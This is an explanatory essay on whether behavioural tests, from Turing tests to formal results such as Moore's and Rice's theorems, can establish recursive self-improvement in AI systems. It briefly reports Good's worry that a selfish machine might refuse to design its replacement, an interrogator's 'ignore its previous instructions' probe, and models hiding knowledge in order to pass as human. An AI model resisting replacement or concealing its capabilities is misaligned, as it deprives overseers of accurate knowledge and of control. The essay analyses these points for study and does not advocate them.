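# Whether behavioural tests can establish recursive self-improvement in AI systems

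## What recursive self-improvement is and what a test would have to show

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes improvements that leave it, or its successors, better at making further improvements. The idea dates from the early 1960s, when the best programs played draughts and proved elementary theorems. It has since become a practical matter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) records that people now use AI to help write the code of new AI systems and to run experiments that improve them. The easiest way to test whether a given system can improve itself recursively would be to set it some tasks and watch. How much such a test can establish depends on exactly what is being claimed, and on how often a system without the ability would do just as well.

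The classic argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

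Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into an engineering proposal. In the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and defined it as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described how people would build a primitive but complete system, which would use whatever intelligence it had to rebuild its own parts. On his account, a seed AI already needs some general intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems and learn new skills across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. He also expected human programmers to do nearly all of the improving in the early stages.

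Good's argument starts from a machine defined as better than people at everything, including AI research. It therefore assumes the skill in question and offers no way of recognising a machine that has it. It also relies on an unstated step. The first machine has to build a second that is better at building machines, the second has to do the same for a third, and so on. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports that the philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap by assuming that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next system. Chalmers also recognised that this assumption could fail, because the properties that people want to amplify might have little to do with the ability to design better software.

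### Four claims about one coding agent

"This system can recursively self-improve" can mean at least four things, and a single example is enough to pull them apart. Take a coding agent: a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it reads files, writes code, runs the code and tries again. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call the software around the model its harness. The harness includes the prompts, the tools, the memory and the control code, and an agent can edit all of these, which makes harness editing the most concrete case of an agent that rewrites itself. Suppose that this agent solves 40 of a fixed set of 100 programming tasks. (The agent and its scores are invented.)

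**Research skill** is the ability to do the work that improves AI systems, whether or not it is applied to the system itself. The agent might have plenty of this skill and still fail to improve itself. For example, it might raise the score of another team's small agent by removing a wasteful step, but find nothing that helps in a copy of its own program, which is larger and more tangled. The minimum complexity a system needs to improve itself may be more than that system can understand. Yampolskiy calls this possibility the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron of the tall tales who pulls himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Yampolskiy's example is a squirrel, which doesn't understand how a squirrel's brain works.

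**Self-improvement** is a change that a system makes to itself or its successor and that raises performance on some task. Suppose an agent edits its own program so that it retries whenever its code fails a check, and its score rises from 40 to 50. Retrying helps with programming tasks, but it may not help the agent think up the next edit. A tester can check this by asking the old and new versions to each improve a copy of the new program. If each finds edits worth 2 points, the agent has improved itself, but its improver, meaning whatever proposes and selects the changes, is no better than before.

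Yampolskiy gives a real example of a type of program that behaves much like this, the optimising compiler, which takes source code and produces a faster version. Running the compiler on its own source code might make it 20% more efficient, and a second run might add 3%, until after a few more rounds there is nothing left to gain. The percentages are illustrative. The gains stop because the compiler gets faster at applying the same optimisations but never acquires new ones.

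**Recursive self-improvement** requires that the change also raise the ability to make further changes. Suppose the agent's first edit instead added a log of which past edits helped, which the agent consults before proposing the next one. The score still goes from 40 to 50. On the shared job, though, the old version finds edits worth 2 points and the new version finds edits worth 6, so the new version is better at making improvements. Someone who watched only the score would see the gain fall from 10 points in the first round to 6 and might conclude that nothing recursive was going on, when the gain fell because the easy edits had already been made. Comparing the two versions on the same job reveals the recursion, even if the gains are shrinking from round to round.

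The agent may well go on to gain 3 points, then 1, and then stop at 60, because each version is better than the last at finding edits but also faces a harder search. That is recursion without **self-sustaining acceleration**, which means that each gain comes faster than the last without growing outside inputs. Yudkowsky allowed for this case in 2002, when he wrote that an improvement may let the AI go back and improve a component again, and that this second round need not make a third one possible. In growth models, the condition for such acceleration is exact. Roughly, researchers have to improve faster than ideas become scarce. The definition excludes growing outside inputs because, if the company doubles the agent's computing budget every round, the gains may grow every round and the budget could be the whole explanation.

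Writers disagree about where in this list the term "recursive" starts to apply. Yampolskiy requires a system to get "better at getting better" and holds that a true case would escape diminishing returns altogether, so the agent that stalls at 60 would not qualify. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for almost any loop in which AI helps to build better AI, including loops whose gains soon fade. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement of an agent and still disagree about whether it is recursive, so it is easier to keep the four claims separate and ask for the evidence on each.

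### Capacity, occurrence and the meaning of "self"

Each of the four also has two versions. One is about capacity, or what would happen under stated conditions, such as write access to the program, a week of computing time and no human help. The other is about occurrence, or what has happened. If the company locks the agent's files, no self-improvement occurs, but the agent's capacity for it under those conditions does not change.

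If recursive self-improvement occurs, that proves a capacity for it, but only in whatever did the improving. Suppose an agent proposes fifty edits and an engineer picks the one that works. The engineer is then part of the improver, and the episode shows what the two can do together, not whether the agent could have picked the right edit alone. Picking the right edit is quite possibly the harder half of the job.

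This is where the word "self" causes trouble, because people use it for at least three different things.

In the seed AI picture, the "self" in self-improvement means one program and its files. But Yampolskiy points out that a recursive improver might replace most of its source code from one generation to the next, and he asks what "self" would then refer to. He suggests dropping the word and speaking of recursive source-code improvement, in which a system builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

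Good's argument uses the second picture, in which a system builds its successor. The "self" that improves is then a series of machines, each designed by the one before. Good noticed early that a machine might improve itself without building a successor. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined that people would teach a machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". Yampolskiy would not count that as recursive self-improvement, because adding more of the same kind of memory makes a system faster but no better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory could count.

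The third "self" is a whole company, whose staff, models and computers together produce the next model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes this case even when people still do almost all the work. Yampolskiy classes it as indirect improvement and doubts that the word "self" applies, since the scientists in the loop stay the same. Chen and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree, depending on whether a person reviews every change, a person audits the results of an automatic check, or nobody checks the improvements. Nearly all the papers they survey belong to the middle group.

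The difference matters a lot for evidence. A company's models could write most of the code for their successors while the staff decide which experiments are worth running. The company might then be getting better at improving its models, even though a model working alone might make no progress. In 2002, Yudkowsky described a stage like this, in which the AI has taken over a significant portion of the programmers' work but their creativity still drives almost all of the progress. A model's share of the work is therefore a poor guide to what it could do without the staff.

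Self-improvement is also harder to test when a system runs many copies of one model. Good thought that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. Today's agents often run as many instances of the same trained model. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a self-improvement loop needs varied inputs, or the agents converge on the same tasks and ideas. If he is right, a thousand copies of the coding agent may be equivalent to a much smaller research team, and a test of one copy would not reveal this.

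### What a pass is worth

A behavioural test uses only what a system does in response to inputs. The best-known example is the Turing test, which a machine passes when a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. To test the coding agent, a tester might give it a slow program and time the version it returns. The tester would not examine the agent's code, the internal states of its model or how the company built it.

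This leaves out some facts that bear directly on the four claims. An agent that worked out how to make a program faster can return the same file as one that had the exercise and its solution in its training data. The output also doesn't show whether an engineer wrote the log of past edits attributed to the agent. Testing a single version provides no evidence about recursion, which is a relation between versions. A tester can fill that last gap with a behavioural test that gives the old and new versions the same job, but this costs more and requires the company to have kept the old version.

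What would it take for such a test to *establish* a claim? Proof in the mathematical sense is too much to ask of any test. A more useful standard is how much more likely a pass is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two likelihoods fixes how far a pass should move anyone's opinion:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of capable systems ÷ pass rate of incapable systems)

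A pass is stronger evidence of recursive self-improvement when fewer incapable systems also pass. Suppose a tester initially gives a system a 10% chance of having the ability, and 90% of capable systems pass the test. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be capable, and 90 of those would pass. If 30% of the 900 incapable systems also pass, that adds 270 passes. Only 90 of the 360 systems that pass are then capable, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to 25%. If only 1% of incapable systems pass, that adds 9 passes. Then 90 of the 99 systems that pass are capable, so a pass raises the probability to about 91%.

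The test was equally good at catching capable systems in both cases. Making it better at that would hardly have helped. If every capable system passed and 30% of the incapable ones still did, a pass would bring the probability to 27%. The strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how rarely a system without the ability passes. Passing a hard test is therefore strong evidence only if an incapable system cannot get around what makes the test hard.

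Two independent passes on the weaker test would raise the probability from 10% to 50%, and three would raise it to 75%. But if one flaw, such as answers in the training data, lets the same incapable systems pass every time, the second pass adds little evidence and the third adds even less.

The starting figure of 10% is a judgement, and somebody who starts at 1% will end up lower after the same test result. Testing is useless only to someone who is already certain. Good followed this Bayesian approach, in which evidence updates a prior belief. Gizmodo recounts that he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, so that he could still learn from new data if any arose.

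A pass on the same test is also stronger evidence for some of the four claims than for others, because each claim requires different systems to fail. Suppose the test is whether the coding agent can raise its own score by editing its own program. An agent that cannot improve itself will rarely pass, except through lucky edits or noise in the scoring, so a pass is good evidence of self-improvement. For recursion, agents that can add a retry rule but then improve no further would also have to fail. They pass easily, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and a pass barely changes the probability of recursion.

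Estimating the two pass rates is harder for recursive self-improvement than for most abilities. A medical test can be tried on patients whose illness doctors have already confirmed by other means. But in 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working recursively self-improving software, and the great majority of the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed in July 2026 is still of the bounded kind. Without an agreed set of positive cases, the 90% in the example has to be an assumption. The other rate can be investigated, because systems without the ability are easy to find. A tester can run them through the test, and can also deliberately build systems that pass without having the ability, to see how hard that is.

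## Formal results on what inputs and outputs can reveal

Some of the limits on behavioural tests are mathematical, and the oldest results concern machines far simpler than any AI system. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. (A Gedanken-experiment is a thought experiment.) Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state and the input determine the next state, and the output depends only on the current state.

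### Ten rounds and the eleventh

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it. For any machine, someone could build another that contains a copy of it and an input counter, follows the copy until the experiment ends, and then behaves differently. Both machines produce the same record, so the record can't show which one was tested. Testing several identical copies doesn't help, because the counter only has to count past the longest run.

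For example, suppose machine A has a button and a lamp that never lights. Machine B looks the same, but its lamp lights on the eleventh press and stays on. A tester who presses either machine's button ten times sees the lamp stay dark. Machine A needs only one state, while machine B needs twelve, with eleven to count from 0 to 10 presses while the lamp is off and one for when the lamp is on.

Now suppose the tester knows that the machine has at most eleven states. If the lamp stays off through ten presses, it will never light. Counting its starting state, the machine has by then gone through a sequence of eleven states. If they were all different, it has no others left to visit. If any two were the same, it is already repeating a loop. Either way, the machine has been in every state it will ever reach, and the lamp was off in all of them. If the limit were twelve states, the tester would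 need eleven presses.

A limit on the number of states makes a finite experiment possible, but the experiment can still take too long to be practical. For example, a lock with ten buttons that opens only after the right ten presses in a row needs just eleven states, one fewer than machine B. But there are ten billion possible codes, and each press completes at most one of them. At one press a second, trying them all could take more than 300 years. Real computers have far more states. One gigabyte of memory can be in 2^8,000,000,000 states, so knowing the size of the memory is almost no help.

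Moore's result for a single machine also requires that the machine can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, one wrong input might make some states permanently unreachable. Software testers can usually avoid this problem by restoring a saved copy.

The example also applies to the coding agent that edits its own program. An agent that permanently stops improving after ten rounds and one that makes a breakthrough in the eleventh can have identical records for the first ten. A finite record of behaviour therefore cannot prove whether an agent can keep improving, but it can still be evidence. Machine B has an unusual design, and a tester may have good reason to think that such machines are rare, though Moore's theorem gives no estimate of how rare they are.

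### A table that talks

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who edited the volume containing Moore's paper, pointed out in its preface that a machine could in principle store a response to every possible input. Such a machine would pass Alan Turing's test without thinking in any ordinary sense.

The philosopher Ned Block developed this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a questioner could type at every point in any conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers might base the replies on what a particular person would say. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass any Turing test of up to an hour, but the intelligence in its answers would be that person's. Block concluded that tests of behaviour alone cannot establish that a system is intelligent, because intelligence also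 depends on how the system produces its answers.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that such a machine is logically possible, but argues that a test can rule it out for all practical purposes if people accept a very small chance of error and a weak assumption about what could physically exist.

In computer science, an interactive proof is a method by which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a claim is true by answering repeated questions. Suppose the prover claims that two huge networks of dots and lines are different, and not two drawings of the same network. The verifier can't check this directly, so she secretly picks one of the two at random, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ, but he can only guess if they are the same. By guessing,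 he has a one in two chance of passing one round and about a one in a million chance of passing twenty.

Shieber applies the same reasoning to a capacity. If a system can handle fewer than half of all possible questions and a tester draws k questions at random, the chance that the system gets more than three-quarters of them right is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. (For 300 questions Shieber gives 1 in 10^10, but the formula gives about 1 in 140 million.) The result depends on the random draw, so it applies to an idealised version of a test with human judges, who ask whatever comes to mind.

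This deals with luck, but Block's table doesn't rely on luck. What rules it out is its size. English is predictable enough that each further character carries only about one bit of information, equivalent to one choice between two equally likely options. A conversation of 400 characters, or roughly 70 words, then involves 400 such choices:

2^400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^120 possible conversations

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If each atom stored one conversation, a lookup table using all of them would cover about one possible conversation in 10^40, and a tester who drew conversations at random would almost certainly pick one that was missing. A system that keeps passing must therefore compute its replies in some more compact way.

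Shieber's argument resembles Moore's result about machines with a known number of states. In both cases the tester assumes a limit on the machine's size, which questioning alone could not establish, and this makes a finite record far more informative. Shieber claims only to have answered Block. His argument leaves open the possibility that a compact program might lack intelligence for some other reason.

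### From intelligence to self-improvement

The argument against memorised answers carries over to self-improvement if the tester draws fresh problems from a large enough pool. A program of 50 bytes is 400 bits long, so there are as many possible 50-byte programs as there are conversations in the example, and no table could hold an improvement for each of them. But a table with only 100 entries could cover a published benchmark of 100 problems, so repeating that benchmark every year cannot rule out a table.

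The statistics also partly apply to research skill. Suppose a tester can generate small programs at random and automatically check whether the agent has made each one faster. If the agent succeeds on three-quarters of 1,000 such programs, it can almost certainly speed up at least half of all programs of that kind. The result covers only programs of that kind. Nobody knows how to sample at random from the problems of AI research, many of which have not come up yet.

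Recursion is harder to establish, partly because rounds of self-improvement, unlike separate conversations, are not independent samples. Each round produces the version of the agent that will attempt the next, so a tester can't set round eleven until round ten is finished. Rerunning all ten rounds a thousand times would show how reliably the agent gets through them, but it would provide no sample of the eleventh.

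A system that passes a test for recursive self-improvement without having the ability can also be much smaller than Block's counterexample for intelligence, a table that would not fit in the universe. The agent that only added a retry rule is one such system, and it would run on a laptop, so no plausible limit on size excludes it.

Comparing the old and new versions on the same job does exclude it, and a tester can repeat the comparison on hundreds of freshly drawn jobs until luck is no longer a plausible explanation. This would show that version two is a better improver than version one on jobs of that kind. It would not show whether version three will be better than version two, because Moore's point about the eleventh round fully applies there.

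### What reading the code can settle

Opening machine B would reveal the counter without anyone pressing the button, but inspection also has a formal limit, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

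No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will improve itself. This follows from Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, improves itself by some method that works. The new program will improve itself only if P finishes, so a procedure that could always recognise self-improving programs would also reveal whether any given P finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

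*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-improvement. If a measure of performance depends only on what a program computes, and some programs meet a given standard on that measure while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every possible successor whether it meets the standard. The paper's version leaves out speed, which is an awkward omission because an optimising compiler makes a program faster without changing its answers. The construction with program P also covers speed.

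The theorem rules out only a procedure that works for *all* programs. It allows procedures that are right about a great many programs and return "don't know" for the rest. It also allows a proof that one particular program will improve itself, or that it never will. Questions with a time limit are also decidable. A tester can find out whether a program improves itself within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. But a computer with 8 billion bits of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, which is far too many to check in practice.

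Inspection can therefore settle many cases that behaviour leaves open, but it isn't guaranteed to. It is also much easier when there is a counter to find. A trained language model's behaviour depends mostly on a very large collection of numbers, which nobody can read line by line as they would ordinary code.

### Scoring a system instead of identifying it

Some researchers gave up on identifying the machine and asked how well it does on average. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined the intelligence of an agent π as:

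Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, which can be any task that gives rewards and that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum runs over all such environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million.

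The measure is purely behavioural and expresses general intelligence as a single number, but it has serious faults as a test. In *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests* (2012), Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that it requires infinitely many environments and unlimited time in each. No program can compute K in general. The measure also ignores how fast the agent works, and it places more than 99% of the weight on environments less than 8 bits long.

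That last fault makes the score unsuitable for testing recursive self-improvement. A realistic job in AI research would take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, and at 1,000 bits the weight is already about 10^−301. Two agents could therefore have practically the same score even if only one of them could do AI research.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe an imitation test like Turing's, but without humans. The basic version picks a program A at random, favouring simple programs. A second program, B, answers the same questions and sees A's answer to each one after giving its own. B's score is the proportion of questions on which the two answers agree. Like Moore's experimenter, B has to work out an unknown machine from its behaviour, but B only has to predict well on average.

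To make the test recursive, the tester scores a large population of programs in this way. The tester then repeats this over further levels, with the high scorers at each level more likely to serve as the program to imitate at the next. In theory the programs become harder and more interesting to imitate at each level. The full procedure is uncomputable, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest rating programs through matches between pairs, as in chess. They admit that the ratings might be inconsistent, because a low-rated program could be better at imitating a high-rated one than the other way round. Some quite unintelligent programs may also be harder to imitate than intelligent ones.

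The word "recursive" here describes the test, and none of the programs rewrites itself. A high rating is evidence of an ability to learn from observation. That ability would probably help a system that improves AI, but a system could have it without ever finding an improvement to anything.

A score for the ability to improve has to measure improvement directly. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, models a self-improving system as a finite set of programs, each of which produces other programs with fixed probabilities. The system runs its current program to produce a candidate, which it keeps only if the candidate has a better score. A program's score is the expected number of steps from that program to the best one in the set, so a lower score means a better improver, regardless of how the program performs on other tasks.

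Wang works through an example with four programs, of which program 1 is the best. Program 2 produces program 1 three times out of four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average to reach it. Program 3 produces each of the four with equal probability. A quarter of its candidates are program 1, a quarter are program 2, which needs another 4/3 steps on average, and the system rejects the rest, so program 3 needs 8/3 steps on average. Program 4 never produces program 1 directly, but 58% of its candidates are program 2, so it reaches program 1 in about 3.06 steps on average.

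Wang also ran simulations with sets of up to about a million programs, where each "program" was just a list of probabilities. The expected number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the size of the set, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. This small number of steps makes the self-improvement look more efficient than it is, because the scores computed beforehand already contain the answer. As Wang acknowledges, computing those scores takes longer than checking every program one by one.

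The formulation is still useful as a definition, because it gives "better at making improvements" an exact meaning and separates it from being better at a task. To apply it to a real system, a tester would have to know which program is best and what every program is likely to produce. Wang suggests giving each program a design task whose result the tester can evaluate, which is essentially the comparison on a shared job. This assumes that doing well on such a task predicts progress in later rounds. The model also doesn't produce self-sustaining acceleration, because the process ends once it reaches the best program in a finite set.

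### Accepting a change only on proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, uses proofs instead of the scores that Wang uses. The machine begins with one program that works on ordinary tasks and another that searches for mathematical proofs about the machine itself. The search starts from axioms describing the hardware, the rewards, the environment and the machine's initial code, and its target is a proof that making a particular rewrite now has a higher expected reward than continuing to search. When a checker confirms such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

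The machine could find other rewrites later if it kept searching, so the proof has to show that making the present rewrite is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber argued from this that every rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal. Zhang and colleagues state the conditions as requiring that the axioms be consistent and able to express the measure of reward. Consistency seems too weak for a guarantee about the real world, because consistent axioms can still describe the hardware or the environment wrongly.

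Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this design, because the machine doesn't have to determine whether every possible rewrite is useful. It ignores any rewrite that it can't prove useful, so it may wait forever. Many good changes may have no proof that the machine can find in a reasonable time. Zhang and colleagues also describe the Löbian obstacle: a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness. A machine therefore can't fully certify a successor that relies on the same system of reasoning. Researchers building self-editing agents today have dropped the proofs and have the agents test their changes empirically.

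The Gödel machine is also an extreme example of a capacity that behaviour doesn't reveal. Until it finds its first proof, a tester sees only the work of its original task program. The tester could watch its outputs for years without seeing any sign that it can rewrite itself, though its designer could know this from the code.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose that a system must cross a threshold before it can keep improving itself without help. They take the idea from John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build ones at least as complex as themselves. They argue that the equivalent threshold for AI is introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation. They leave aside the question of conscious experience.

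The mathematics is based on Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result which implies that a program can obtain and use its own complete source code. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own text. The theorem resolves one version of the worry behind Yampolskiy's Munchausen obstacle by showing that a program can hold a full description of itself, though the program may still not understand that description well enough to improve itself. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that reads its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself.

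They prove two main theorems about such programs. One is that a program of this kind can reach any source code through a finite series of self-edits. The other is that, under certain assumptions, any system that can deliberately rewrite every part of itself must contain a description of itself and some machinery for reading it. They call the threshold a conjecture, and say that crossing it would not guarantee better performance.

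How much the theorems show about recursive self-improvement depends on their assumptions:

- **The simulation stops after a fixed number of steps.** This is what makes the evaluation computable despite Rice's theorem. But if the limit is ten presses, machines A and B receive the same evaluation.
- **The evaluator is simply given.** The proof that every source code is reachable uses an evaluator that accepts everything and works through possible texts one at a time. Worse programs are as reachable as better ones, so the theorem is about modification and not improvement.
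- **Nobody supplies the system with its own code.** A coding agent that opens its program files on a disk breaks this assumption, and then the theorem no longer requires an internal description. Zhang and colleagues regard such an agent as dependent on outside support. For a question about capacity under stated conditions, access to the files is just one of the conditions.
- **The system computes its own changes.** This excludes random mutation followed by selection, although Zhang and colleagues accept that such a process might reach the same programs eventually.
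- **The system can rewrite every part of itself.** Recursive self-improvement doesn't need this. An agent that can edit only its log of past edits may become better at finding the next one, even if it can never touch the model that it runs on.

The last of these is the most damaging to the conjecture. The theorem shows what *complete* self-modification requires, but partial self-modification may be enough for many rounds of recursive improvement. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have crossed the threshold, partly because a model has no established access to its own weights, the numbers it acquired in training. This lack of access would be a strong reason to doubt that a model can improve itself alone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an agent can improve itself if it has a copy of its files and a way to train a successor.

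Introspection is also hard to test from the outside. A model that reports being unsure of an answer may be repeating the way people write when they are unsure. Zhang and colleagues review mixed evidence. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests some private access to information about itself. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on their knowledge of language and found no such advantage after accounting for how similar the models were.

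## Whether passing for a human shows the ability to improve AI

Alan Turing described his game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. Turing proposed the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too unclear to discuss. He liked the question-and-answer format because it can cover almost any field of human activity.

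Turing also predicted that by about 2000 machines would fool average interrogators 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. People often treat this figure as the pass mark. It came up again when the press reported that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. Aaronson points out in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* that Turing never made 30% a condition for passing. Turing's sample dialogue, which touches on Mr Pickwick and Christmas, was far beyond what Goostman or any earlier chatbot could manage.

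In the article that describes the game, Turing remarked that a machine might help to write its own programs, but he didn't present the game as a test of self-improvement. Others have connected the two. Korb accepts the common complaint that a typed conversation doesn't test whether a system can deal with the physical world. He still thinks passing a genuine Turing test would be enough to launch the Technological Singularity, the upheaval many people expect from an intelligence explosion.

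### What a perfect pass would require

Yampolskiy has argued that the Turing test is "AI-complete", meaning that it is as hard as general intelligence. The term is modelled on complexity theory, in which a problem is complete for a class if every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Translation into the Turing test is easy because the judge can ask the machine to solve any problem that people can solve and write down, such as a crossword clue or a chess position. If the machine does much worse than a person would, the judge may realise that it is not human. A machine that could pass every possible Turing test would therefore have to match people on all such problems.

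Real tests are much easier than that, because interrogators have time for only a few questions and may not ask hard ones. But even if an interrogator could ask any number of hard questions, the machine would have to do only as well as the human witness. Suppose the interrogator asks both witnesses how to train a language model with half the usual computing power. If the human witness is a nurse or a bus driver, the honest answer is probably "I don't know", and the machine can say the same without revealing whether it could have done better. Most people can't do AI research, so even a perfect record against ordinary people would not be direct evidence that a machine can.

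Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in *General intelligence test*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. He argued that a pass is not definitive evidence of general intelligence if engineers optimised the system for the test. If a bus-scheduling program unexpectedly conversed as well as a person, the best explanation would be some general ability that serves both purposes. But if engineers had spent years optimising it for conversation, it might be good only at that. Optimising for the test makes a pass weaker evidence because more systems without general intelligence will pass. Armstrong thought that such systems might need only existing online conversations and some reasonably clever algorithms, rather than anything like Block's impossibly large table of stored replies.

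Armstrong proposed looking for stupidity instead. He defined a general intelligence as a system that doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment. He suggested that the tester choose a task outside the system's area of competence, keep the choice secret and feel free to change the rules or cheat. A chat program might have to find the puppy in a video, or control a robot arm well enough to catch a ball.

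Other members of the forum complained that "stupidly" has no clear meaning and that individual people would fail too. Armstrong had already accepted that people are stupid in many domains, and he treated general intelligence as a matter of degree. A more awkward problem is that the tester needs to know what the engineers built into the system. Catching a ball is impressive if the program worked out how from its general abilities, but much less so if somebody added a ball-catching module. A purely behavioural test leaves out this part of the system's history.

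The test is also hard to apply to language models, because their training text covers so many subjects that few written tasks are clearly unfamiliar. A tester could choose AI research as the surprise task, but the test would then measure research skill directly, and asking whether the system can pass for a human would be unnecessary.

### What happened when language models took the test

Language models have since passed some versions of the game. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used a simpler version in which each participant talked to a single witness for five minutes. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

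Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, returned to Turing's two-witness version of the test. This version is probably harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. They ran the experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates and then replicated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the interrogator. The interrogator saw the two conversations side by side and had five minutes before choosing which witness was human. The 1,023 games in the analysis had a median length of eight messages.

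Every language model received a basic prompt with some background, including the rules and recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 (a model from Meta) also received instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had done best in a trial of five prompts. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

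| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine as convincing as a person would win half of its games. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half in both groups, so interrogators usually picked it as the human over the real person. The students could not reliably tell Llama with the persona from a human, and the Prolific group picked it more often than the real person. Random guessing would also produce a score of 50%, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. ELIZA clearly lost, which shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing.

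The persona had a bigger effect than the choice of model. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. Instructions to use slang seem unlikely to have doubled the model's ability to do AI research.

The lowest scores also make it hard to infer research skill from the results. GPT-4o scored slightly below ELIZA, and GPT-4.5 without the persona did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group, although both GPT models can write working programs and ELIZA can't. ELIZA was judged human in nearly one game in four, so even if a capable system won every game, a single verdict of "human" would be only about four times as likely for that system as for ELIZA.

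The conversations help to explain these results. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly justified their verdicts by the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. The few who said something bizarre, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were right more often. Interrogators also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it lacked knowledge that any AI should have. To pass, a model has to hide some of its knowledge, which could easily include any knowledge of AI research.

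GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test by writing replies based on its prompt and the conversation so far. It did not improve itself in the process, and its success didn't set off an intelligence explosion. This refutes the simplest version of the claim, that any machine which passes any Turing test will rapidly improve itself. It is much weaker evidence that the model couldn't improve itself, because nobody in the experiment gave it access to its code and weights, a computing budget and time to try.

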